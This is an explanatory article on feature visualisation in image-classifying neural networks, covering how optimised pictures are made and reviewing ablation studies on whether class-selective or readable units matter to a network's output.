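# Feature visualisation and the objection that readable neurons may not matter to the network

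## Feature visualisation and the two objections to it

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying the inside of an artificial neural network, most often one that classifies images. A researcher picks a small part of a trained network and has a computer generate a picture that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. The picture might resemble a curve, a patch of fur or a heap of dog snouts, and the researcher takes it as a clue to what the part detects. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the technique as activation maximisation, a name still in use.

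Feature visualisation belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how networks turn inputs into outputs. It has had critics since at least 2018. Some doubt that the parts with clear pictures matter much to the network's output, and others doubt that the pictures mean what they seem to mean.

### Units, layers, directions and features

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel and outputs a score for every class, such as "tabby cat" or "minivan". In between, the numbers pass through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the products and, in most networks of this kind, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

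Training sets the weights by automatically adjusting them little by little until the scores match the labels on a large collection of images. Nobody decides what a neuron in the middle of the network will respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

A convolutional network, the usual kind for images before about 2020, applies the same neuron at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. Here, a unit means either a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a whole feature map. Many of the examples come from InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Labels for InceptionV1 units give the layer and the unit number, so 4e:55 is unit 55 in the layer "mixed4e".

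Units also work in combination. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in one layer, for example 0.8 times one unit's activation plus 0.6 times another's. It is called a direction because, if each unit in the layer is an axis of a space, the combination points somewhere in that space. A single unit is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on every other unit. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added together a unit that responded to black-and-white images and one that responded to mosaics, and the picture for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic.

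A feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input, whether a single unit or a direction in activation space represents it. A feature need not correspond to anything a person could name.

### Making the picture

The computer starts from an image of random noise and feeds it to the network. For every pixel, it calculates how much the chosen unit's activation would rise or fall if the pixel's colour changed slightly. This is the pixel's derivative, and all the derivatives together form the gradient. The computer nudges each pixel in whichever direction raises the activation, then repeats the process with the altered image, 2,560 times in the recipe of *Feature Visualization*. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that training relies on the same kind of calculation, but uses it to change the weights, which stay fixed here.

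In general form, the goal is to find the image

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is an image and $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives it. $R(x)$ is a penalty, or regulariser, which grows as the image becomes less like a legible picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe its job as keeping the result among images that look natural. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the activation. The expression "arg max" means the image for which the whole bracket is largest, although in practice the procedure finds only a local peak, an image that no small change would improve.

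The two terms are easy to follow for a unit in the first layer. If we ignore the cut-off at zero, its activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x$. With no penalty there is no best image, because doubling the contrast always doubles the activation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman subtracted the penalty $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, which grows with the square of the pixel values. With this penalty, setting the gradient to zero gives $x^{*} = w/2\lambda$, so the best image is the unit's own weights drawn as a picture, and it gets fainter as $\lambda$ grows. Erhan and colleagues achieved much the same thing by rescaling the image to a fixed overall size after each step. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and tiny patches of photographs. For each unit they tried nine random starting images, and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern.

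In deeper networks, optimising an image for a unit without a suitable penalty produces a field of fine, meaningless texture to which the unit still responds strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these textures to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Much of the work since then has gone into suppressing the textures. One method penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also discourages real edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts before each optimisation step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes can build up. It serves the same purpose as $R$ without adding an explicit term to the formula.

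The strongest form of regularisation uses a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the second model. No amount of regularisation is neutral, because too little leaves noise and too much means the researcher is, in effect, looking at photographs again.

The technique remains in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies the formula above to the summed activations of several units at once. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The worry about the penalty also remains. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed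 regularisers may introduce biases from outside the network.

### What drives a unit, and what a unit does

Optimising a picture can help separate features that occur together in photographs, which is hard to do by searching a dataset for the photographs that make a unit fire. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, gives the example of unit 4b:409 in InceptionV1, which fires for pictures of dogs' heads. The unit might detect dogs' heads, but it could equally respond to snouts alone or to a kind of fur found only on heads, since any photograph of a dog's head contains all of these. The optimised picture for this unit combines snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head, which favours the view that it detects whole heads. The optimisation starts from noise, so whatever appears in the picture is there because it raised the unit's activation or because the penalty favoured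 it.

That is evidence about causes, which is the technique's main advantage over a search through photographs. But it concerns only what drives a unit, meaning the input properties that make it fire. What the unit does, meaning how its activity affects later layers and the output, is a separate causal question, and people who see a striking picture can mistakenly think they have answered both.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put the distinction in symbols by cutting the network in two at the unit's layer. The first part turns an image $x$ into the unit's activation $a(x)$ and the activations $r(x)$ of all the other units in that layer. The second part, call it $g$, turns those into the output:

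$$f(x) = g\big(a(x),\, r(x)\big)$$

An explanation of what drives the unit approximates the function from $x$ to $a(x)$. An explanation of what the unit does approximates the function from the unit's value to the output, with the rest of the layer held fixed. Oikarinen and colleagues treat these as different problems that may need different methods, and think an ideal explanation would cover both. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction and counts image synthesis among the methods for explaining what makes a component activate.

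The formula for feature visualisation shows this, because $g$ does not appear in it. If every weight leading out of a unit were set to zero, the unit's picture would stay the same, even though nothing downstream would depend on the unit. Learning what the unit does requires intervening on the unit itself. The standard method is ablation, which fixes the unit's activity, usually at zero, and measures how the output changes. The size of the change is the unit's importance relative to a chosen measure, such as accuracy over all classes or accuracy on one. The last layer is an exception, because a unit's activation there is itself the score for a class and there is no later part of the network for it to affect.

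The literature has not always distinguished what a unit responds to from what it does in the network. Erhan and colleagues justified their method by arguing that the pattern producing the strongest response could be a good first approximation to "what a unit is doing". Names such as "dog-head detector" also blur the distinction, since they suggest that the unit has a function. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find the same confusion in work on language models, where a written description that correctly predicts when a feature fires does not confirm the feature's causal role.

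### The two arguments

The first objection is about what units do. It can be called the argument from unimportance:

1. To understand a network is to understand the units on which its output depends.
2. Units with clear meanings are no more important to the output than units without them.
3. Feature visualisation gives a usable explanation only of units with clear meanings.
4. So feature visualisation explains the wrong units.

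The first premise is intuitive but assumes that units matter individually. If two units do the same work, removing either one may change nothing, even though the output depends on the pair. Only the second premise can be tested directly by experiment, and the result depends heavily on how one measures clarity of meaning and importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) relied on an ablation experiment when they warned, in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, that activation maximisation "may be misleading". The conclusion also needs the third premise, which critics usually leave unstated.

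The second objection, the argument from misreading, is about what drives units:

1. The picture shows an input that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible.
2. What produces the strongest response may differ from what drives the unit on ordinary inputs.
3. People read the picture as showing what drives the unit on ordinary inputs.
4. So the meaning they take from it may be wrong.

The two objections are independent. A picture could show exactly what activates a unit that contributes nothing to the network, or it could mislead about a unit that is essential to the network.

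The technique's own advocates support the second premise. *Feature Visualization* warns that even a genuine picture may show only one "facet" of what a unit responds to. The picture for unit 143 in the layer mixed4a had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the formula that favoured differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges curving upward, so fur texture in general was a better hypothesis. The dataset photographs that made the unit fire broadly supported this, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

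Looking only at strong responses has a further drawback, which Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary unit that fires for pets. It fires for images of two dogs and a cat, but not for images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" fits the first three images as well as "pet" does. Only the images that don't activate the unit rule out "animal", and feature visualisation in its usual form doesn't produce such images.

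### The dispute as "Zoom In" describes it

The best-known case for readable units is *Zoom In*, an essay that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2020. It proposes that features are the basic units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. It also proposes that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can understand too. The essay describes these claims as speculative.

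Their glossary defines a meaningful feature as one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input". Floppy ears and curves both count as such properties, and the response need not be perfectly clean. The word "genuinely" rules out misreadings, such as calling a unit that responds to fur a meaningful dog detector because dogs have fur. The definition doesn't require any effect on the network's output, so a unit could meet it without influencing anything. The argument from unimportance, even if sound, would therefore challenge only the usefulness of meaningful features for understanding the network, not their existence.

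Olah and colleagues also conceded that many units are not meaningful in this sense. Some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Their example, unit 4e:55, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualisations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the unit is not responding to a common factor, such as a shape that a bonnet shares with a face. A single picture of such a unit could easily leave out one of the things it responds to.

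Polysemantic units also make it harder to read the connections between layers. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible links, and nobody can consider them separately. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks develop polysemantic units because they can then fit more features into a limited number of units. In InceptionV1 they found a unit that detected cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spread this unit's signal over several units that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition. Where it occurs, it makes more sense to visualise a direction than a unit, and the formula handles directions just as well. However, *Feature Visualization* admitted in 2017 to having "almost no clue" how to pick meaningful directions, and random ones were interpretable less often than single units.

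Olah and colleagues described researchers as divided over whether meaningful features exist at all. Many thought it almost trivial that meaningful neurons exist, while many others were deeply sceptical. Olah and colleagues thought part of the trouble was a lack of words to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they believed that the typical neuron or direction is understandable. This was partly a forecast, because Olah said in a talk the same year that, of roughly 10,000 neurons studied, the team understood about 3,000 "quite well". Coverage was much better in the early layers, at around 80%.

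The essay cites one paper for each of the two sceptical arguments. For the argument about misreading, it cites a 2019 study by Donnelly and Roegiest of a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. For the argument about unimportance, it cites the ablation study by Morcos and colleagues. According to the essay, this study suggests that meaningful features are less important than uninterpretable ones. Morcos and Barrett, who both worked on the study, made a weaker claim when writing for a general audience. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018), they wrote that interpretable neurons are "no more important" than confusing ones. If readable units mattered less, a method that explained only them would focus on the wrong units. But if they matter equally, the method explains a fair sample of the units that matter, and the objection becomes that it leaves out the rest.

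## Deleting class-selective units from image classifiers

The experiment behind the argument from unimportance began as a study of memorisation. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know why some networks generalise, classifying new images correctly, while others only memorise their training images. They guessed that a network that memorises would depend more on its individual units, and they tested this by deleting units. They then asked whether the units that did the most damage when deleted were those that respond mainly to one class of image.

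### The networks and the choice of zero

Morcos and colleagues used three networks. The smallest classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had two layers of 128 units between input and output, and every unit took input from the whole previous layer. The second, an 11-layer convolutional network with 2,816 feature maps in total, sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. The largest classified ImageNet photographs. It was a 50-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with extra connections that skip over layers.

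They deleted units by ablation, leaving all the weights as they were. But at what value should they fix a unit's activation? Suppose a unit in the next layer takes input from two units with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$. Fixing the first at a constant $c$ changes the total like this:

$$b + w_1 a_1(x) + w_2 a_2(x) \;\longrightarrow\; (b + w_1 c) + w_2 a_2(x)$$

Here $b$ is a constant that the network learned along with its weights. Whatever $c$ is, the deleted unit no longer carries any information about the image $x$. The choice of $c$ still matters because it shifts the total by a fixed amount.

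On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing feature maps at their average activations did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero, so they used zero in all their experiments. This is surprising, because using the average preserves the next layer's average input. The researchers didn't explain the result, but they noted that a value the unit rarely takes could do drastic harm, and the average may be such a value. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, whose activation was exactly zero for about 83% of images, so zero is a more typical value for it than its average.

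The finding doesn't hold everywhere. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, compared the two values in small networks without convolutions. Which value did less damage depended on the activation function, the regularisation during training and the order in which they deleted units. Fixing a unit at zero may also lower accuracy even when the network loses no information. For example, a unit that outputs 5 for every image carries no information about the image, but zeroing it removes a constant that later layers depend on.

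### Memorising networks are easier to break

Morcos and colleagues forced networks to memorise by shuffling the labels on some of the training images, so that a photograph of a cat might be labelled "ship". No pattern connects such images to their labels, so a network can only memorise them. They trained networks with different fractions of shuffled labels, then deleted more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Every network started near 100% and ended at chance. The networks with shuffled labels reached chance after fewer deletions, although a larger fraction of shuffled labels didn't always mean a faster fall. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding random noise to all the units at once also reduced accuracy more in the memorising networks.

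Their explanation is that a memorising network has to use more of the directions available to it, because a list of arbitrary labels takes more information to store than a rule does. A random deletion is then more likely to remove something the network uses.

Morcos and colleagues also found this pattern in 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on the true labels. The networks had the same design and differed only in their starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). The five that generalised best lost less accuracy as units were deleted than the five that generalised worst. For another 192 networks with different training settings, they plotted each network's accuracy against the number of units deleted and measured the area under the curve. This area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images, so deleting units could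 predict how well a network generalised without testing it on new images.

Morcos and colleagues chose the units to delete at random, so these results don't concern readable units in particular. The link to selectivity came from batch normalisation, a training method that rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch of images. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it withstood deletion much better than networks trained without it, and their units were much less selective for single classes. This suggested that selective units may not be much use. The evidence was only a correlation, since batch normalisation changes many other things about a network, but it gave Morcos and colleagues a reason to test selective units directly.

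### The selectivity index

To measure how selective a unit is, Morcos and colleagues borrowed an index from neuroscience. They averaged the unit's activation over all the test images in each class, first averaging over positions if the unit was a feature map. They then compared the highest class average, $\mu_{\max}$, with the average over all the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

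A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Gale and colleagues report that a fairly selective unit in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise scenes, had an average activation of 131.9 for photographs of buses and 16.1 for everything else. Treating buses as one class gives an index of (131.9 − 16.1) / (131.9 + 16.1), or 0.78. An unselective unit that averaged 0.9 for one class and 0.8 for the rest would have an index of 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06.

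That low score can be misleading. Gale and colleagues constructed artificial data for a unit with an index of 0.06 in which the images that activated the unit most strongly all came from one class. A researcher could have used the unit to identify that class, because its activation was slightly but reliably higher for those images. The index can also overstate selectivity. A unit that activates for only one image gets a perfect score of 1, even though it misses every other image of the same class.

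With many classes, a high score doesn't even mean that a unit responds mainly to one class. In the last hidden layer of AlexNet, Gale and colleagues found that the average index was 0.848 for a unit's top class and 0.831 for its second. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

Morcos and colleagues also acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would score low on the index. For example, suppose a unit in the CIFAR-10 network had an activation of 10 for every image in five of the ten classes and zero for the other five. Its highest class average would be 10 and its average over the other nine classes would be 40/9, or about 4.4, so its index would be only 0.38. Yet knowing whether the unit fired would halve the number of possible classes, which is one bit of information. A unit that fires for exactly one class has an index of 1 but gives only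 0.47 bits on average, because nine times out of ten it rules out just one class.

### Selectivity compared with damage

Morcos and colleagues now had a selectivity index for each unit and a measure of its importance, which was how much the network's loss on test images rose when they deleted the unit. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, grows as the network gives less probability to the right answers. They compared the two measures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated.

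On MNIST the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, and deleting many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues gave no single figure for ImageNet, but again found that deleting highly selective feature maps did no more damage than deleting unselective ones. In 2020, *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* reported a compatible result: deleting some selective units improved classification.

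The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came almost entirely from the early layers, while the later layers showed no relationship. Selectivity rose with depth while the damage from deletion fell, so comparing units from different layers could produce a negative correlation even if none existed within any layer. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause damage of 5 and 6 when deleted, and two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7 and cause damage of 1 and 2. Within each layer, deleting the more selective unit does more damage, but the rank correlation between selectivity and damage across all four units is −0.6.

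Amjad and colleagues found this reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, in networks trained on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. When they ranked units across a whole network, the most selective ones seemed no more important than the others, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked units within each layer, deleting the more selective ones generally did more harm, at least in networks whose units output zero when their total input is negative.

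This doesn't overturn the original result. Morcos and colleagues had also calculated the correlations layer by layer and found no positive relationship in their convolutional networks. Amjad and colleagues used a different measure of selectivity and deleted units in groups, partly because other units may do the same work as a deleted one. Their own results were inconclusive for networks trained with batch normalisation, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. The safest reading is that the relationship depends on the network and the layer, and that a correlation over all layers at once is hard to interpret.

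In one of two checks of their own, Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class and so captures information about several classes, as in the five-class unit above. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of a unit's importance, although it seemed to have some relationship with the damage from deleting units in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. This check answers much of the complaint about units that are informative about several classes. It doesn't address units that carry little information about class by themselves but supply something that later layers depend on.

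The other check used the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights. Engineers who shrink networks by removing units had already found that this sum predicts how much damage a removal will do. If selectivity were also a good predictor, the two measures should have been correlated. They were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network. Some units do matter more than others, and the sum of their weights can help to find them, but class selectivity does not. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) later wrote in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that the units critical to a network were as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones.

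### From classes to features

In their discussion, Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly class-selective units might even harm a network, and they cited the same result when warning that activation maximisation "may be misleading". But they never generated an optimised picture or asked anyone to interpret one, so their data support a warning about feature visualisation only if the class-selective units are the ones with readable pictures. Morcos and Barrett made that assumption in their popular account, where the example of an interpretable neuron fires only for cats and the confusing neuron fires for a seemingly random mixture of things.

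Gale and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in AlexNet. They generated 100 pictures for each unit, using a second network to keep them realistic, and asked people whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. In the last convolutional layer, at least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the units, about 11. Where the viewers agreed on what they saw, their answer never matched the class for which the unit had its highest selectivity index. For one unit, everybody saw objects and the consensus was "dogs", but the unit's selectivity index was highest for computer monitors. In the following layer, the answers matched for 18.9% of the units that people could interpret consistently.

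Viewers were told not to count common colours, shapes or textures, so the 4.3% does not estimate how many units are readable in general. The mismatch is still a serious problem for the inference, because ranking units by class selectivity does not rank them by how clear their pictures are, and it can give a unit a quite different meaning from the one people see.

The problem is worse for simple features. A unit that detects horizontal edges might respond about equally to ships, lorries and cats, which would put its index near zero. The index would then group it with the confusing units, even though its optimised picture would be an easily readable set of horizontal stripes. Such detectors are common in early layers, the part of InceptionV1 that Olah's team understood best. It was also in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network that units with low class selectivity mattered more. Many of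 these important units could have been readable detectors of edges or textures. Morcos and colleagues didn't check, so this is a guess, but their data fit it as well as they fit the view that readable units are unimportant.

They said that a class can be seen as a very abstract feature, so their results might extend to features in general, but that they had not measured selectivity for features and could not tell. Their warning about activation maximisation comes immediately before this caveat in the paper and has been repeated much more widely.

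Ukita (2018), in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*, measured the effect of deleting orientation-selective units. These units respond more strongly to edges or stripes at one angle than at others, whatever object the edges or stripes belong to. According to the summary in *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), networks with more orientation-selective units tended to generalise better, and deleting highly orientation-selective units reduced accuracy more than deleting units with little preference for any angle. Amjad and colleagues add that the harm came from deletions in the shallow layers, and that deleting filters in deeper layers had little overall effect.

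Ukita's result therefore contradicts the claim that units with clear meanings are no more important than the rest, at least for orientation in the layers where one would most expect to find it. The result covers only orientation, and an orientation index does not directly measure readability, but stripes at a particular angle are the sort of thing an optimised picture can show. Leavitt and Morcos, one of whom had led the original deletion study, accepted that Ukita's work "demonstrates the importance of some types of selectivity", but stressed that orientation is far less abstract than class.

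Unlike class selectivity, orientation selectivity can be measured without class labels. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) showed striped patterns at 36 angles to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network that can combine information from the whole image in its first layer. They represented each of a unit's responses as an arrow, with its length showing the strength of the response. The arrow pointed at twice the angle of the stripes, so that stripes half a turn apart, which look the same, gave the same direction. They divided the length of the combined arrow by the sum of the individual lengths. The result is 0 if a unit responds equally to all angles and 1 if it responds to only one. During training, early-to-middle layers gained orientation-selective units, while deeper layers lost selectivity.

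The importance of low-level features can depend on how the network was trained, however. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* compares a conventionally trained network with one whose training imitated early visual development. Deleting first-layer units with weak colour tuning affected accuracy differently from deleting those with strong colour tuning, and the difference was larger in the network with developmental training. The same was true of tuning for fine detail.

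## The bed unit and other detectors whose loss harms a few classes

Morcos and colleagues judged each unit by how much deleting it raised the loss averaged over all the test images. This average can hide large effects on a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted single units in much the same way but also recorded the change in accuracy for each class. They agreed that losing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but found that it could severely reduce accuracy for particular classes.

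### One unit and 365 classes

They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet fires for beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over all classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

These figures are compatible because each class makes up only 1/365 of the average. The test set had 200 images per class, or 73,000 in total. A loss of 23 points on youth hostels means 46 more mistakes, which lowers overall accuracy by 46/73,000, or about 0.06 points. Bedrooms add another 0.04. These two classes account for about half of the overall drop, which is small enough to be mistaken for noise.

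Averaging would hide less in the smaller networks in the original study. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have only ten classes each, so a 23-point loss in one class would lower the average by 2.3 points. Averaging may well have hidden important units in the ImageNet network, but it can't easily explain why so many selective units in the MNIST network seemed not to matter.

Other units behaved like the bed unit. Ablating a unit that fires for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs. In the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when ablated. But no single ablation in the three layers plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Accuracy on a few classes improved slightly, with no obvious connection to what the ablated unit detected.

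There is a statistical catch in looking at the worst-hit class. Among 365 classes, some class will always come off worst, even if the ablation only causes random errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore needed a baseline, and they got one by ablating random directions instead of units. If $h$ is the list of activations in a layer and $q$ is a direction of length one, removing that direction means

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; h - (q \cdot h)\,q$$

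Removing $q$ sets a single unit to zero and leaves the others unchanged if $q$ points along that unit's axis, but changes many units slightly if $q$ is random. In both AlexNet and the ResNet, removing single units harmed the worst-hit class more than removing random directions did. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The large losses in single classes therefore have something to do with units in particular, and don't come only from picking the worst of 365 classes.

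### Two measures of importance

Zhou and colleagues then compared damage with the selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues had used. Removing a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy, as the original study had found, but more damage to the worst-hit class. The size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage. The published plots record a loss as a negative number, so a negative correlation between selectivity and accuracy change means that removing more selective units did more damage.

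How closely a unit matched a visual concept, such as "bed" or "tree", was also related to the damage its loss caused in the worst-hit class, though less strongly. Zhou and colleagues suggested that these units spread their contribution over many classes, which makes sense for a tree detector.

Barrett and colleagues gave the reversal little weight. They described the correlation between selectivity and worst-class damage as significant but relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. They wrote that some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. The correlations also pooled units from different layers, so they are open to the same objection as the pooled correlations in the original study.

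Training may account for some of the disagreement. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, ablating a unit did less damage in every convolutional layer to the class that suffered most. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, so single units may have mattered less in the networks they studied.

### Whether the right class suffers

In reply, Leavitt and Morcos accepted that ablating class-selective units can harm performance on particular classes, but noted that the affected class was "not always the same class the unit was selective for". When the two classes differ, a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its role in the network.

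Zhou's team trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's properties, which class would lose most when the unit was ablated. They trained it on three copies of AlexNet with different starting weights and tested it on two more. It was right 38.1% of the time when given the unit's selectivity for every class, and 38.7% when given the unit's match with every visual concept. Combining the predictions from several properties raised this only to 39.1%. With 365 classes to choose from, this is far better than guessing, but the prediction was still wrong for about three units in five.

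The objection counts more against class selectivity than against pictures. One unit in the ImageNet AlexNet fires for trade signs on a white background, and removing it made the network worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. No single class label would suggest this, but a picture of lettering on white might. Similarly, someone who knew that unit 115 fires for beds could have guessed that removing it would make the network worse at recognising youth hostels, whichever class had the highest average activation. Zhou and colleagues thought that the most damaged classes matched the pictures very well, but they were describing a handful of examples and did not ask people to predict the damage from the pictures. The pictures were also photographs that activated the unit strongly, not optimised images.

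### Removing sets of units

If several units contribute to recognising a class, removing them together should do more harm than removing one. Zhou and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing whichever remaining unit's loss most harmed recognition of a chosen class. Averaged over all the Places classes, removing five units from the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference.

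Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did a more careful version with VGG-16, also trained on Places. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much damage each did to one class on the training images, then measured the effect of removing groups on held-out images. This guards against choosing units that happened to do harm on the test images. Their measure for a single class was accuracy at telling it apart from all the others, on a balanced set where guessing scores 50%. The results for ski resorts were:

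| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without the top 20, the network could hardly recognise a ski resort, yet its overall accuracy fell by less than one point. With only those 20 left, it could still tell ski resorts from other scenes but could do almost nothing else. Across the 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class left accuracy on that class at 53.0% on average, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

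This study also comes closer than the earlier ones to testing the claim that units with clear meanings are no more important than the rest, because it measured meaning without using class selectivity. A separate network marked where each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours, appeared in an image. Bau and colleagues then compared the regions where a unit's activation was in its top 1% with the regions containing a concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either. The unit that best matched aeroplanes scored only 9.0%, but its peak activation alone could separate aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy.

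Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes tended to match a concept more closely than units that were important for one class or none. By this measure, readable units tended to matter more. However, a unit that responds to something missing from the list of concepts will score badly, however clear its picture is.

### Switching units on in an image generator

Ablation only shows what happens when a unit is missing. Bau and colleagues also forced units to be active in a generative adversarial network, which turns random numbers into realistic images. The image is this network's output instead of its input, so a unit that is active where a tree will appear cannot be detecting the tree.

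They used a generator trained to produce pictures of churches. They ranked the units in one layer by how well their activity matched the trees in the finished images, then set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them.

Next they took the 20 units that best matched doors and set them to high values at chosen places in the image. Doors appeared, in a size and style that suited the building. Adding a door was easy where there was already a window and almost impossible on a tree or in the sky. These units help cause doors, but their effect depends on the activity around them, so "door unit" is a fair description of their role only in a building.

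In a generator of kitchen scenes, one unit's activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the image would contain a large window. But many images had large windows when the unit was inactive. Bau and colleagues took this as a sign that other units could produce windows too.

### Two units doing the same job

Suppose two units both output 1 if an image contains a bed and 0 if it does not. A unit in the next layer adds their outputs and reports a bed if the total is above 0.5:

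| | Total for an image with a bed | Bed reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Both units intact | 2 | Yes |
| First unit ablated | 1 | Yes |
| Second unit ablated | 1 | Yes |
| Both ablated | 0 | No |

The network can't recognise beds without this pair of units, yet each unit has an importance of zero when tested alone. Adding the two results therefore wrongly suggests that the pair doesn't matter.

Amjad and colleagues give a similar example with duplicate units, and another in which selectivity, rather than single ablation, misses units that matter. In the second example, a task has two classes, and each of two units is on or off independently of the class, but the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Neither unit carries any information about the class by itself, so both would look useless on any measure of selectivity. But ablating either one reduces the network to guessing.

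Real networks contain much duplication, as Amjad and colleagues found when they deleted units in groups. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 500 units in its fourth hidden layer. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network could no longer classify images, although 100 of those same units were enough for full accuracy. The layer before had little duplication. About 70 of its units were active, and removing them left the network unable to classify images, while removing all the others made almost no difference. They also cite Meyes and colleagues, who found that removing two units together from a small digit classifier often did more harm than the combined harm of removing each one separately.

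In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the critics acknowledge that these group deletions, unlike deletions of single units, suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial.

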